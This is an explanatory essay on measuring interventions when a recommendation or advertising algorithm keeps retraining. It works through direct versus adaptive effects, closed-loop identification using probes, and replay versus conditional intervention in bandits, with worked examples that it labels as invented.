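# Separating the Effect of an Intervention from an Adaptive Algorithm's Response to It

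## Direct effect, adaptive response and total effect

Video feeds, advertising systems and tutoring programs use learning algorithms to choose what each person sees next. The people who run these systems also change them by hand, for example by adding a reminder, a rule or a new lesson. Such a deliberate change is an intervention, and whoever makes it and checks the metrics afterwards is the operator. The algorithm keeps learning after the intervention, from data that the intervention has altered. If a metric then changes, the cause may be the intervention, the algorithm's adjustment, or both. The two effects can also cancel out and leave the metric unchanged.

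Suppose a video service wants people to watch less after eleven at night, so it adds a reminder to take a break that appears from that time. The service's ranking algorithm retrains every day on recent viewing to maximize watch time. The reminder leads some people to stop earlier. Those who carry on are probably the keenest viewers, so more of the late-night data now comes from them. Retraining on this data may well change how the algorithm ranks late-night videos, even if it wasn't designed to counteract the reminder.

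Regulators have begun to ask for reminders of this kind. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published in February, the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok needs effective screen time breaks, including at night, and an adapted recommender system. TikTok had earlier tested a time prompt with a default of 60 minutes a day. Average use fell from around 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) by OPB, an American public broadcaster. The prompt may barely work, but the figure would be the same if the prompt cut use by ten minutes and retraining the feed added back eight and a half.

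### The serving policy and how it changes

A serving policy is the rule by which the algorithm currently chooses what each person sees. It takes inputs, such as a person's viewing history, the time of day and the last thing they clicked, and turns them into a ranked list. The list can therefore change from one minute to the next while the rule stays the same.

Netflix's homepage shows both kinds of change. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the service often builds the page a few rows at a time, feeding the person's latest actions on the earlier rows into the model before each new batch. This is a fast response, because the inputs change while the rule stays the same. The engineers also retrain the model daily on the latest day's data mixed with a sample of older data. This retraining replaces the rule. If a reminder makes someone abandon a thriller halfway, the next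 rows may differ within seconds, but the rule will not change until the next update.

Here we count fast responses as part of the direct effect, because the serving policy stays fixed while they happen. This is a choice, and someone who wanted to know everything that personalization contributes would exclude them from the direct effect.

Some systems retrain so often that an experimenter cannot assume a test is too short for retraining to matter. ByteDance's Monolith system sends newly learned parameters to its servers at intervals of minutes, according to *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022). *TAGR* (2026) reports that Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which serves more than 400 million people a day, trains continually in small batches and periodically sends the results to the serving machines. On systems like these, a person watching for one evening can be served by many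 versions of the policy.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the loop a compact form. Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the operator deploys that model. Each round of retraining then picks the parameters that minimize the prediction error on the data from the round before:

θ(next) = the θ with the smallest error on D(θ(current))

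A reminder first affects this loop through D. The same model then produces different data, which changes the next model and the data after that. Within a few rounds, the service may be running a policy it would never have reached without the reminder.

### Potential outcomes and the no-interference assumption

The standard way to measure an intervention's effect is a randomized experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test. The operator chooses at random who gets the reminder, then compares the two groups.

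The reasoning behind it uses potential outcomes. Each person has two: Y(1), the minutes they would watch with the reminder, and Y(0), the minutes they would watch without it. Jerzy Neyman introduced this notation in 1923. The effect on one person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person either gets the reminder or does not. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat this as a problem of missing data, with at least one of the two outcomes missing for everybody. The difference between the two groups' means still estimates the average effect, because the lottery makes the groups alike apart from chance.

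That argument depends on what the statistician Donald Rubin called the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out its two parts. The first is no interference, which means that a person's outcome does not depend on which treatment other people receive. Vaccines violate this, since my risk of infection depends on whether my neighbours are vaccinated. The second is that the treatment has no hidden versions, so "got the reminder" means the same thing for everyone.

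A retraining algorithm can violate both the assumption that one user's treatment doesn't affect other users and the assumption that every treated user gets the same treatment. If one model learns from all users' records, sending reminders to half of them changes the rankings that the other half see. A reminder added to the first day's feed is also a different treatment from the same reminder added to a feed that has adapted for a month.

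*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) models each person's outcome as a function of their own assignment and the training data available at the time, which depend on everyone's assignment. The total effect is the outcome when everyone gets the treatment and the algorithm has been trained on data from that condition, minus the outcome when nobody gets it and the algorithm has been trained on data from that condition instead. An ordinary trial shows one of these two outcomes for each person, but a trial in which both arms feed one pool of data shows neither, because the algorithm has been trained on a mixture of data from treated and untreated people. The paper deals with comparisons between two ranking algorithms, but the same definition applies to a reminder with little change.

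### Four outcomes and three effects

Let Y(a, p) be the average late-night minutes per user on some date after the launch. The first argument, a, is 1 if people get the reminder and 0 if they do not. The second, p, is the serving policy. The policy p(0) is the one the algorithm would have learned by that date had the reminder never existed, and p(1) is the one it learns when everyone gets the reminder. p(0) is not the launch-day policy, because the algorithm would have kept retraining without the reminder.

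The three effects are differences between these outcomes:

Direct effect = Y(1, p(0)) − Y(0, p(0))

Adaptive response = Y(1, p(1)) − Y(1, p(0))

Total effect = Y(1, p(1)) − Y(0, p(0))

Adding the first two lines cancels Y(1, p(0)), so the direct effect and the adaptive response always sum to the total effect.

Here is an invented example. Before the launch, people watch 40 minutes a night on average. A month later the four possible outcomes, in minutes per user, are these:

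| | Policy learned without the reminder, p(0) | Policy learned with the reminder, p(1) |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 42 | 46 |
| Reminder | 37 | 43 |

In the log, the figure rises from 40 minutes to 43, but it would have reached 42 without the reminder, so the total effect is 43 − 42 = +1. This is the sum of a direct effect of 37 − 42 = −5 and an adaptive response of 43 − 37 = +6. The reminder works, but the retrained feed more than offsets it. A team that knew only the 3-minute rise, or even only the total effect, might conclude that the reminder had backfired, scrap it, and leave unchanged the ranking objective that cancelled its effect.

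After a full launch, the operator observes only one of the four cells, the 43. Observing the others requires deliberate experimental designs, which are described later. If the operator withdraws the reminder, people face the combination behind the 46, a feed shaped by a reminder that nobody gets, until the algorithm relearns, even though this combination looks the most artificial of the four. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies this situation after the end of a real sleep-reminder campaign.

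### Why the split depends on the order

The calculation above adds the reminder first and then changes the policy. If the policy changes first, that change adds 46 − 42 = 4 minutes, and the reminder then contributes 43 − 46 = −3 minutes. The total is still +1, but the reminder's part is now −3 instead of −5, and the policy change's part is +4 instead of +6.

The reason is that the reminder works less well on the retrained feed. It removes 5 minutes under p(0) and only 3 under p(1). The gap is the interaction:

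Y(1, p(1)) − Y(0, p(1)) − Y(1, p(0)) + Y(0, p(0)) = 43 − 46 − 37 + 42 = +2

These 2 minutes arise only when the reminder and the new policy are present together, so the order of calculation determines whether they count toward the direct effect or the adaptive response. Calculating the reminder's effect first puts them in the adaptive response. This order is a convention, though there is some reason to prefer it because the reminder comes first and the algorithm adjusts afterwards. Anyone who reports a split should state the order used.

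Medical statisticians have known about this difficulty for decades from studying causes that work partly through an intermediate variable, which here is the serving policy. In 1992, James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the quantities corresponding to −5 and +6 under the names "pure direct effect" and "total indirect effect", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses the terms "total direct effect" and "pure indirect effect" for the other pair, corresponding to −3 and +4.

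Mixing the pairs is an easy mistake, and it can give the total effect the wrong sign. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines "natural" direct and indirect effects, both measured from the untreated starting point. In the example they are −5 and +4. Adding them gives −1, a small success, but the true total is +1, a small failure. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change keeps the reminder but restores the old policy, which moves viewing from 43 to 37, or −6, so the total is −5 − (−6) = +1. In a linear model, where the reminder removes the same number of minutes whatever the feed, the effect of the reverse change is the forward effect with its sign flipped, so adding the natural direct and indirect effects gives the correct total.

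*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* uses an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie that shows how much the order can matter. A drug activates a protein, and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other. Counting the drug first attributes the whole cure to the protein, because the drug has no effect alone. Reversing the order attributes the whole cure to the drug. Since the cure comes entirely from their interaction, it can't be divided into a share for each.

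### Which effect the operator needs

The +1 is a real effect of the reminder, not a contaminated version of the −5. People on this service watch 43 minutes with the reminder in place and would watch 42 without it. An operator deciding on a rollout needs this total effect if the service's algorithm will keep retraining. Brennan and colleagues also argue that a test should measure the feedback loop within one algorithm and suppress only the leakage of data between the two algorithms being compared. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, likewise define their target in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* as the effect of a full launch after the whole system has settled.

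Pearl's medical example has the same structure. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. A health authority needs the total effect if it wants to know whether the drug helps the population, given how people use aspirin.

For testing a theory of behaviour, such as whether an interruption helps tired people to stop watching, the direct effect (−5) is far more relevant than the total effect (+1). A psychologist who took the total effect as evidence that reminders make people watch more would be attributing the ranking algorithm's response to human psychology. Direct effects can also generalise better to other populations. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis, so its total effect varies with how likely the women in a population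 are to become pregnant without it, while its direct effect is a biological relationship that holds across populations.

An operator who plans to replace the algorithm with a new policy q needs to know Y(1, q) − Y(0, q), which is in neither column of the table. The −5 and the −3 measure the same kind of effect under two other policies, and they differ, so a third policy could easily give a third number. The direct effect is still the better starting guess, and the size of the interaction gives a rough idea of how far to trust it. The +6 is close to useless as a forecast because it describes how one algorithm, with one objective, responded to one set of data, and a new algorithm that also retrains will have its own response.

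### People who adapt, and ordinary drift

People, like algorithms, adjust to interventions. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) deals with experiments in which the effect of a change fades as its novelty wears off, or grows as users adjust to it. If a reminder makes people pause in the first week but they dismiss it by reflex in the fourth, its direct effect has shrunk, even if the algorithm's policy has stayed the same. A fading effect is therefore poor evidence that an algorithm has responded.

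People also adjust to the algorithm, or to what they believe about it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 participants a custom-built music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Participants told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it relied mainly on listening time. Because the experimenters controlled the recommendations, only the participants were adapting. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported behaving strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignore content they enjoy to avoid getting too much of it.

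The direct effect includes any changes in people's behavior that would occur with the policy held at p(0), while the adaptive response includes changes that occur because the retrained feed shows them different videos.

Content creators' responses are harder to classify. Zheng and Zhao describe a new thumbnail format that looked neutral in tests before launch but positive afterwards. They suggest that either creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, or the algorithm gave more exposure to content that the format favoured and so amplified its success. Only the second is an adaptive response in the sense used here, and comparing results before and after launch cannot separate the two.

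Drift is all the change that would have happened without the reminder, from causes such as school holidays, a big football tournament or a shift in taste. In the example, it accounts for the rise from 40 to 42 minutes. Drift also includes the algorithm's ordinary retraining, from the launch-day policy to p(0), which changes the algorithm but is not a response to the reminder.

A randomized experiment controls for drift, because both groups are observed over the same weeks, but it does not by itself measure the total effect. Suppose the service gives the reminder to 1% of its users and trains one model on everyone. The policy stays close to p(0), and the test shows late-night viewing falling by about 5 minutes. If the operator then launches the reminder to all users because of that result, the algorithm retrains on the new data, and late-night viewing ends up a minute higher than it would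 have been without the reminder.

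## What monitoring data can show when an algorithm is correcting the metric

A good thermostat keeps a house at about 20 degrees all winter by making the furnace burn more fuel on colder days. Daily fuel use therefore has no correlation with indoor temperature, even though burning fuel heats the house. Outdoor temperature also has no correlation with indoor temperature, but it has a strong negative correlation with fuel use. Someone who knew nothing about furnaces might misread that correlation as evidence that burning fuel makes the weather colder.

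If a central bank moves interest rates to offset every disturbance to inflation, interest rates and inflation may be almost uncorrelated, and a statistician could easily conclude that monetary policy does nothing. Economists call this puzzle Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Milton Friedman (2003) credited the US central bank with keeping prices much more stable than it had in its first seven decades or so.

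The operator of an advertising system or a feed has the same problem when an algorithm holds a metric near a target. We assume for now that the serving policy is fixed and the operator has only the system's ordinary logs.

### Causes without correlations

Causal-discovery methods try to infer from recorded data which variables cause which. Most rely on Faithfulness, which is roughly the assumption that causes show up as correlations. Under Faithfulness, a correlation is zero only when the layout of the causal links forces it to be. Two causal paths could cancel each other exactly, but the probability of this is zero if the strengths of the links are random.

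In a control system, though, the cancellation is no coincidence, because cancelling disturbances is what the system does. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that adjusts its output for as long as the metric is off target. A random disturbance pushed the metric around, slowly enough for the controller to keep up. These were the correlations over a run of a million time steps:

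| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and metric | Yes | 0.043 |
| Metric and controller's output | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controller's output | No, only through the metric | −0.999 |

In these simulations, correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero. Both pairs of directly linked variables therefore appear uncorrelated, while the two variables without a direct link are almost perfectly correlated. Longer runs or different settings do not change this pattern, so Kennaway calls the violation of Faithfulness robust.

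Measuring most of the disturbances doesn't help much in predicting the metric. The metric in this simulation is the controller's output plus the disturbance, so an analyst who could measure both would predict it perfectly. When Kennaway hid a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between the measurable sum and the metric fell from 1 to 0.13. The controller had made the metric's movements so small that even a modest unmeasured disturbance was much larger than they were.

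This rules out many methods. The classic ones, by Judea Pearl and by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, do not allow causal loops. Lacerda and colleagues' 2008 method allows loops but excludes variables that accumulate over time. They also recommend sampling slowly enough for short-lived movements to die out, but in a control system only those movements carry the causal information. Voortman and colleagues' method for dynamic systems assumes Faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes showed that data can reveal some failures of Faithfulness if a weaker version holds. Kennaway checked this weaker version on a controller with a moving target, and six of the twelve correlations that it requires to be non-zero were zero. I am most worried that the simulated data in these results always fit some causal graph perfectly well, but never the true one, because a discovery program would then return a wrong answer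 without warning.

Platform operators have an advantage over someone running such a program, because they know the algorithm exists and can log what it does. Kennaway recommends the Test for the Controlled Variable, which uses the missing correlation as a clue. The experimenter disturbs something that should move the metric. If the metric barely moves, the experimenter then looks for another variable that moved the opposite way, since that is probably the controller's output.

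### A feedback loop in two equations

Take an advertising system that tries to spend a campaign's budget evenly over the day. Let y be its hourly spending above plan, in dollars, and let u be the algorithm's adjustment to its bids, in cents. Everything else that affects spending, such as the number of people online or the appeal of the ad, goes into d. Then:

y = b·u + d

u = −k·y + r

The number b is the effect of a one-cent higher bid on spending, and k is the strength of the algorithm's correction. The last term, r, is a probe, a small random change to the bids that has nothing to do with d. Solving the two equations gives the values at which the loop settles:

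y = (d + b·r) / (1 + b·k)

u = (r − k·d) / (1 + b·k)

Suppose there is no probe, so r = 0, and an analyst tries to estimate b by regressing y on u. The slope is the covariance of y and u divided by the variance of u. Since u = −k·y, the slope is −k·var(y) / (k²·var(y)), or −1/k. This is the reciprocal of the coefficient in the algorithm's rule, −k, and does not depend on b. If k = 4, the analyst will estimate that raising bids by a cent lowers spending by 25 cents, whether the true effect is two dollars, twenty dollars or nothing.

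With a probe, b becomes measurable. The probe's covariance with y is b·var(r) / (1 + b·k), and its covariance with u is var(r) / (1 + b·k), so

cov(y, r) / cov(u, r) = b

This works because the probe is the one part of u that does not respond to d. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. The analyst has to record the probe and use it in the calculation. If the analyst adds a probe but still regresses y on u, the slope is a weighted average of b and −1/k, with weights var(r) and k²·var(d). If b = 2, k = 4 and the probe has the same variance as d, the slope is about −0.12, which still has the wrong sign.

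Now let the campaign's managers replace the ad's picture with a more attractive one. At unchanged bids, the new picture would raise spending by $9 an hour, so it adds 9 to d. With b = 2 and k = 4, the denominator 1 + b·k is also 9. Spending therefore rises by only $1, and bids fall by 4 cents. Someone who watches only the spending will think that the picture made little difference. The first equation recovers the full amount as the change in y minus b times the change in u:

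1 − 2·(−4) = 9

Monitoring should therefore record the algorithm's effort as well as the metric. The effort here is the bid. In tutoring software that holds success rates constant, it would be the difficulty of the problems. However, the calculation depends on an accurate estimate of b. If the managers believed that b was 1.5, they would get 7 instead of 9. The calculation also attributes every change in d to the picture, so if more people were online that week, their extra clicks would be counted as part of the picture's effect. A randomized comparison between campaigns with the old and new pictures would account for this drift, provided the campaigns do not affect one another.

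The direct effect, as defined earlier, is 1 rather than 9 because it includes the algorithm's fast responses. The 9 is the effect the picture would have if neither the algorithm's rule nor its actions changed. The managers want the 9 if they are asking whether people like the picture, and the 1 if they are asking what will happen to the campaign's spending.

The algorithm's effort can also have side effects. In an example of Kennaway's, a candle next to a thermostat makes the furnace burn less, so the spot by the candle gets no warmer and the rest of the room gets colder. Similarly, the campaign's lower bids could make it lose some auctions to reach people who never cared about the picture, and this would not be visible in the spending figure.

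### Controllers that accumulate error

The algorithm above leaves part of the picture's effect in the metric because its correction is proportional to the error. If spending returned to plan, the correction would be zero and spending would rise again. A stronger correction leaves less of the effect, and with k = 49.5, only 9 cents of the $9 would remain.

Many controllers leave no lasting trace, because they keep adjusting until the error is gone. Suppose the algorithm lowers its bids every hour by a quarter of a cent for each dollar of spending above plan, and keeps all its earlier adjustments:

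u(next hour) = u(this hour) − 0.25·y(this hour)

With b = 2, each adjustment removes half of the remaining error. After the new picture goes up, spending is $9 above plan in the first hour, then $4.50, then $2.25, and within eight hours the excess is below ten cents. Spending averages 75 cents an hour above plan on the first day and practically zero on the second. Bids have settled 4.5 cents lower, and the calculation from the logs still recovers the picture's effect of $9 an hour, since 0 − 2·(−4.5) = 9.

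Engineers call this integral control, because the output is proportional to the sum, or integral, of past errors. Kennaway's simulated controller worked this way, which explains why the correlation between the metric and the output was zero rather than just small. Kennaway proves that a quantity that stays within bounds has zero correlation with its own rate of change over a long enough period. In integral control, the output's rate of change is proportional to the error. An analyst who looked for an association between daily bids and daily spending would find none, even with years of data.

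The algorithm can hide a change in the metric only while it has room to adjust. A furnace already running at full power can't make up for a colder night. Similarly, if the algorithm has already lowered its bids as far as it is allowed to, any further increase in spending will show up in the metric at full size.

### How engineers measure a process inside a loop

Control engineers met this problem long before recommendation algorithms existed. To design a better autopilot, they need to know how a ship responds to its rudder, but they often can't switch off the existing autopilot to find out. They call this task closed-loop identification. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976), published in *Automatica* a year later, surveyed the field. Several researchers had already pointed out that common correlation-based methods return the inverse of the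 regulator, which is the −1/k above.

Time delays change the picture somewhat. Suppose spending depends on the previous hour's spending and bids:

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + noise

If the algorithm follows u = −k·y, then y(t) = (a − b·k)·y(t−1) + noise, and the data determine only the combination a − b·k. If that combination is 0.5 and k = 2, then a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 fit the data, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 0, which would mean that bids have no effect. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing k does not help in this case.

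Switching the regulator makes it possible to determine a and b separately. If the operator sets k to 1 for a while and the combination changes from 0.5 to 0.7, then b must be 0.2 and a must be 0.9, assuming a and b are the same in both periods. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that for a system with one input and one output, two sufficiently different regulators are enough to identify the system, as is a single regulator with an outside signal added to the input.

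Records from a single regulator are sometimes enough, even without a probe. If the algorithm responds to spending from two hours ago instead of one, y(t−1) and u(t−1) no longer move exactly together, and a regression on both can separate their effects. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for a known, linear controller. Ordinary records suffice if the controller's rule is complex enough, or the delay long enough, compared with the system it controls. Otherwise, adding a small probe with enough variety always suffices. But the analyst must know in advance how many past hours matter. Gustavsson and colleagues show that a different model with more lags can fit the same records equally well, so the data cannot confirm the choice afterwards.

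Enqvist's lecture slides in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* sort the available methods into three groups, all of which can be tried on the advertising loop.

The direct method ignores the feedback and fits a model of y from the recorded u, as the regression on lagged values did. It works however complicated the controller is, which is a great advantage with a machine-learning system. But the records must be informative enough, and the model must describe both the process and the noise correctly. In Enqvist's example, with 10,000 samples, a model with the right process but an oversimplified noise term gave a biased answer, while one with the right noise term was accurate.

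The indirect method measures how y responds to the probe, then calculates b from that response and the known rule. In the advertising loop without delays, a one-cent probe raises spending by b / (1 + b·k), or 2/9 of a dollar. If k is 4, b must be 2. But if the operator mistakenly believes that k is 3, the same response implies that b is about 0.67. Few operators could specify their ranking algorithm's k that accurately, so the indirect method seems a poor fit for platforms.

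The joint method measures the probe's effect on both y and u and divides one by the other. This is the covariance ratio described earlier, and it doesn't require knowing k. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) later brought the prediction-error versions of these approaches into a single framework.

A strong controller makes probing harder because it corrects for the probe too. With 1 + b·k = 9, a one-cent probe changes the actual bid by only a ninth of a cent. The standard error of the estimate of b is then nine times what it would be without feedback, so the operator needs 81 times as much data for the same precision. But the controller also shrinks the probe's disruption by the same factor, so the operator can use a probe nine times as large without causing more disruption.

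The survey by Gustavsson and colleagues includes a test on a loaded supertanker of 255,000 tons in the Indian Ocean. In one experiment, instruments recorded the ship's response with no feedback from heading to rudder. In the other, a simple autopilot steered while extra random rudder movements served as the probe. The two models of the ship were similar and about equally accurate, but the variance of the ship's heading was a quarter as large with the autopilot on. An analyst can therefore measure what an algorithm's actions do while it is switched on, as long as somebody can add a probe.

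Platforms usually run several algorithms at once, for ranking, advertising and notifications, and each affects the data that the others receive. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers, 2016) studies networks of connected loops. Whether the data can distinguish one possible network from another typically depends on where outside signals and disturbances enter. A probe in the ranking algorithm may therefore reveal little about the algorithm that sends notifications.

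### Treating a platform as a controller

Regulators and academics usually can't add a probe to somebody else's platform. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask when they can do without one. In their model, x(t) is what a person consumes in week t, such as hours of video in each category, together with any other measurements that matter. The platform's action u(t) is what it recommends. With the letters slightly changed, the model is:

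x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + g(u(t−1)) + ξ(t)

u(t) = h(x(t)) + m(u(t−1))

Consumption, x, depends on last week's consumption, last week's recommendations and a shock ξ(t), such as a news event or a new trend. Recommendations depend on current consumption and the previous recommendations. The aim is to estimate what the paper calls the steerability of consumption, the average change in x when the platform takes one action instead of another. This corresponds to b in the advertising example.

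The obvious approach is to compare people with the same past who received different recommendations. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of past must sometimes occur with every action. Overlap is unlikely when a platform computes its recommendations from people's past, and it becomes less likely the longer the past that an analyst adjusts for. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with American avocado sales, treating price as the action and demand as the consumption, each simplified to high or low. When they adjust for one past period, every combination occurs in the data. When they adjust for nine, 73 of the 145 histories in the data never occur with a high price, and these histories make up about a quarter of the observations.

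Their model removes most of this difficulty because the analyst needs to adjust only for the most recent consumption. The analyst still needs people who had the same x last week but received different recommendations, and the past may fully determine what each person is recommended.

One shock is generally not enough to produce people who watch the same amount but get different recommendations. For example, suppose viewers all start with the same consumption and recommendations, and a shock then changes how much football each of them watches. When the platform responds, everyone who watches three hours gets the same recommendations, so the effect of the football habit can't be separated from that of the recommendations.

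Two shocks in successive weeks solve the problem. Some viewers watch a lot of football in the first week and others watch none. In the second week, a new shock brings some from both groups to exactly three hours. Their current consumption is the same, but their recommendations differ because the platform still takes the first week's recommendations into account. Any average difference in the third week's viewing must come from the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues prove that two shocks are always enough under their assumptions, and that with fewer, no method can succeed from some starting conditions. If all the relationships are linear, one shock can be enough, provided the analyst observes at least one more week of history and the platform's responses are varied enough.

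This argument requires the platform's memory, m. Without it, recommendations would depend only on current consumption, so two people with the same x would always have the same u, whatever shocks they had experienced. The advertising algorithm with u = −k·y has no such memory.

Real platforms could break each of the assumptions:

- **Markov dynamics.** Only the previous week may matter. Cheng and colleagues defend this for platforms on the ground that they retrain daily or hourly on fresh data, and suggest including long-term habits in x. But Netflix mixes a sample of older data into its daily retraining, and a viewer's habits may be hard to compress into a few numbers.
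- **Additivity.** The effect of a recommendation may not depend on what the person already watches. This seems doubtful, since a football fan and someone who hates sport will hardly respond alike to a recommended match. Cheng and colleagues say that their general result extends beyond additive models, so this is probably the least serious of the four.
- **Independent shocks.** A shock in one week must not predict the next week's shock. A football tournament lasts a month. It makes people watch football this week, which leads the platform to recommend football, and it also makes them watch football next week. The analysis would credit the recommendations with the tournament's effect.
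- **Responsive actions.** Changes in consumption must be able to move the recommendations to any possible value. A platform that caps the number of videos per category, or never shows some content to minors, doesn't satisfy this literally.

The shocks also have to be large and varied enough to make every level of consumption possible, and few news events would be. The independence assumption worries me more than the others, because the large events that an outside researcher would naturally use as shocks are also the most likely to last. An operator who can add a probe does not need these assumptions, because the probe is independent by construction.

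### When the rule itself changes

Everything so far assumes that the algorithm's rule stays the same. In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to algorithms that retrain.

Suppose retraining raises k, the strength of the bidding algorithm's correction, from 4 to 8 after the new picture goes up. Spending is then about $0.53 above plan instead of $1, and bids are 4.24 cents lower instead of 4. A forecast based on the old records would have been wrong by almost half. The estimate of b may still hold, and if it does, the logs still give 0.53 − 2·(−4.24) = 9. But b can also change if people react to the rule itself, as participants did in Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment when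 they heard how the player learned their tastes.

If k would have stayed at 4 without the picture, the direct effect is +$1, the adaptive response is −$0.47 and the total effect is +$0.53. The logs after the launch contain only the value 8, so we can't use them to confirm that k would have stayed at 4.

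## Counterfactuals for a system that learns from the intervention

To compare two image classifiers, a company can run both on the same labelled photographs and count the errors, because the choice of classifier doesn't affect the photographs. In a feed, each policy shapes the data that train the next one, so a different policy would have produced different data.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou, Peters and colleagues studied this problem in the advertising system of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Replaying recorded data, as in the photograph example, works only if the analyst knows every relationship on the causal paths from the change to the measured outcome. It doesn't work for ads because nobody has a formula for how a person would respond to an ad they never saw.

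Randomization can sometimes replace that knowledge. On Bing, an ad must reach a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear prominently above the search results. For five weeks, the researchers multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and usually lay between 0.5 and 1.7. They could then estimate the effect of other reserves by reweighting the pages:

estimate = average of [outcome × (probability under the new setting / probability under the setting used)]

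Data from 22 million pages were used to estimate what would happen if reserves were about 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results on other traffic where the reserves had actually been lowered.

However, Bottou and colleagues asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They randomized individual pages rather than people, so the same people and advertisers were exposed to both settings. With lower reserves, people might slowly learn to ignore ads, or the data used to train the next click-prediction model might change. Neither the estimate nor the check could have detected these effects.

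### Replay and conditional intervention

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines the difference precisely for a single training record. Suppose an operator wants to know how the final model would differ if the algorithm had not learned from one viewing session. Replay keeps all later data unchanged and recomputes the updates without that session. Conditional intervention keeps the history only up to that session, then lets the altered algorithm collect new data.

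The two can differ in sign. Rege shows this with a bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the result only for the option it picked. In the example, the options are two videos. People always finish video A and finish video B 99% of the time, so A is slightly better. The algorithm starts with a 25% probability of showing A. On the first night, it shows A, the viewer finishes it, and the update raises that probability to 50%. On the second night, the algorithm picks and updates again.

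Each update for a finished video is divided by the probability of showing that video, so rarely shown videos get larger updates. Removing the first night's update leaves the probability of showing A at 25% instead of 50% on the second night. If the log has the viewer finishing A that night, replay divides by 25%, takes a larger step and ends with A at 99.9% instead of 98.2%. If the log has the viewer finishing B, replay ends with A at 2.3% instead of 1.8%. Replay makes the first night's update seem to have slightly hurt A in both cases because it keeps the second night's video fixed. Without that update, the algorithm would probably show B on the second night, and then it would end up showing B almost always.

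These are the averages from Rege's formulas with a second-night learning rate of 2:

| | Chance of A on the second night | Expected final chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm learns from the first night | 50% | 50.2% |
| First update removed, replay | 50%, as in the log | 51.2% |
| First update removed, conditional intervention | 25% | 26.8% |

Replay estimates the effect of removing the update as +1 percentage point, but the true effect is about −23 points. Rege proves this sign reversal for small changes in a record's weight, and at these settings it also occurs when the update is removed completely.

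The general result splits the effect in two:

effect = expected replay effect + correction for the shift in future data

In the table, this is +1.0 − 24.4 = −23.4 points. For a small change in a record's weight, the correction is a sum over all possible futures. Each term is the change in a future's probability times the final value that future leads to. The correction is zero if the algorithm does not influence which data arrive, as with the photographs.

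Removing a training record affects viewers only by changing the policy, so it has no direct effect and the whole −23.4 is adaptive response. Rege's formula splits this response into the part due to learning differently from the same data and the part due to collecting different data.

The example is extreme because one finished video moves the policy from 50% to 98%. Rege also proves that when the learning rate is small enough and the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between the two answers shrinks at least as fast as the square of the learning rate. Replay may then be a good approximation, but an operator would have to check that the updates are small.

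### Why more replays do not help

Rege proves that an analyst cannot, in general, determine the effect, even after replaying every possible future, not just the one in the log, for every possible weight of the record. This holds even if the analyst also knows how likely each future was under the original algorithm.

The proof needs only two rounds. The first round is always the same, and it leaves the algorithm in state 0 if it learns normally and in state −1 if it does not learn from the record. The second round produces a 1 or a 0, and this result is also the final value. The probability of a 1 is

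1 / (1 + e^(−γ × state))

where γ measures how strongly the environment responds to the algorithm's state.

When the algorithm learns normally, its state is 0 and the probability of a 1 is 50%. Replay holds the second result fixed, so the final value never changes and the replay effect is zero. Both hold for every γ. But if the algorithm doesn't learn from the record, the probability of a 1 falls to 12% when γ = 2, stays at 50% when γ = 0 and rises to 88% when γ = −2. The replay information is identical in these three environments, so no calculation based on it can distinguish them. To learn γ, somebody has to observe the environment while the algorithm is in a state other than 0.

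### When logs are enough, and what to record

There is an important exception. Suppose the algorithm's state affects future data only through the probabilities of its actions. People may still react to what they have seen, as long as the log includes what they have seen. The analyst can then extend the Bing reweighting to many rounds. For each recorded future, the weight is a product over the rounds:

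weight = product of [action's probability under the altered policy / its probability under the policy used]

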